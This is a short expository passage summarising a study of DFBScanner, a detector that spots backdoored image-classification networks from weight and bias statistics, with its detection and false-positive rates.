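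Yu and colleagues found different signs of backdoors in different networks. A blended backdoor in one ResNet-18 raised the target class's bias without noticeably raising its average weight, while an ISSBA backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18 gave the target class's weights an unusually long lower tail. DFBScanner therefore combines several indicators and compares them with those of clean models. It flagged 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models, which covered 20 types of trigger, and 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model.
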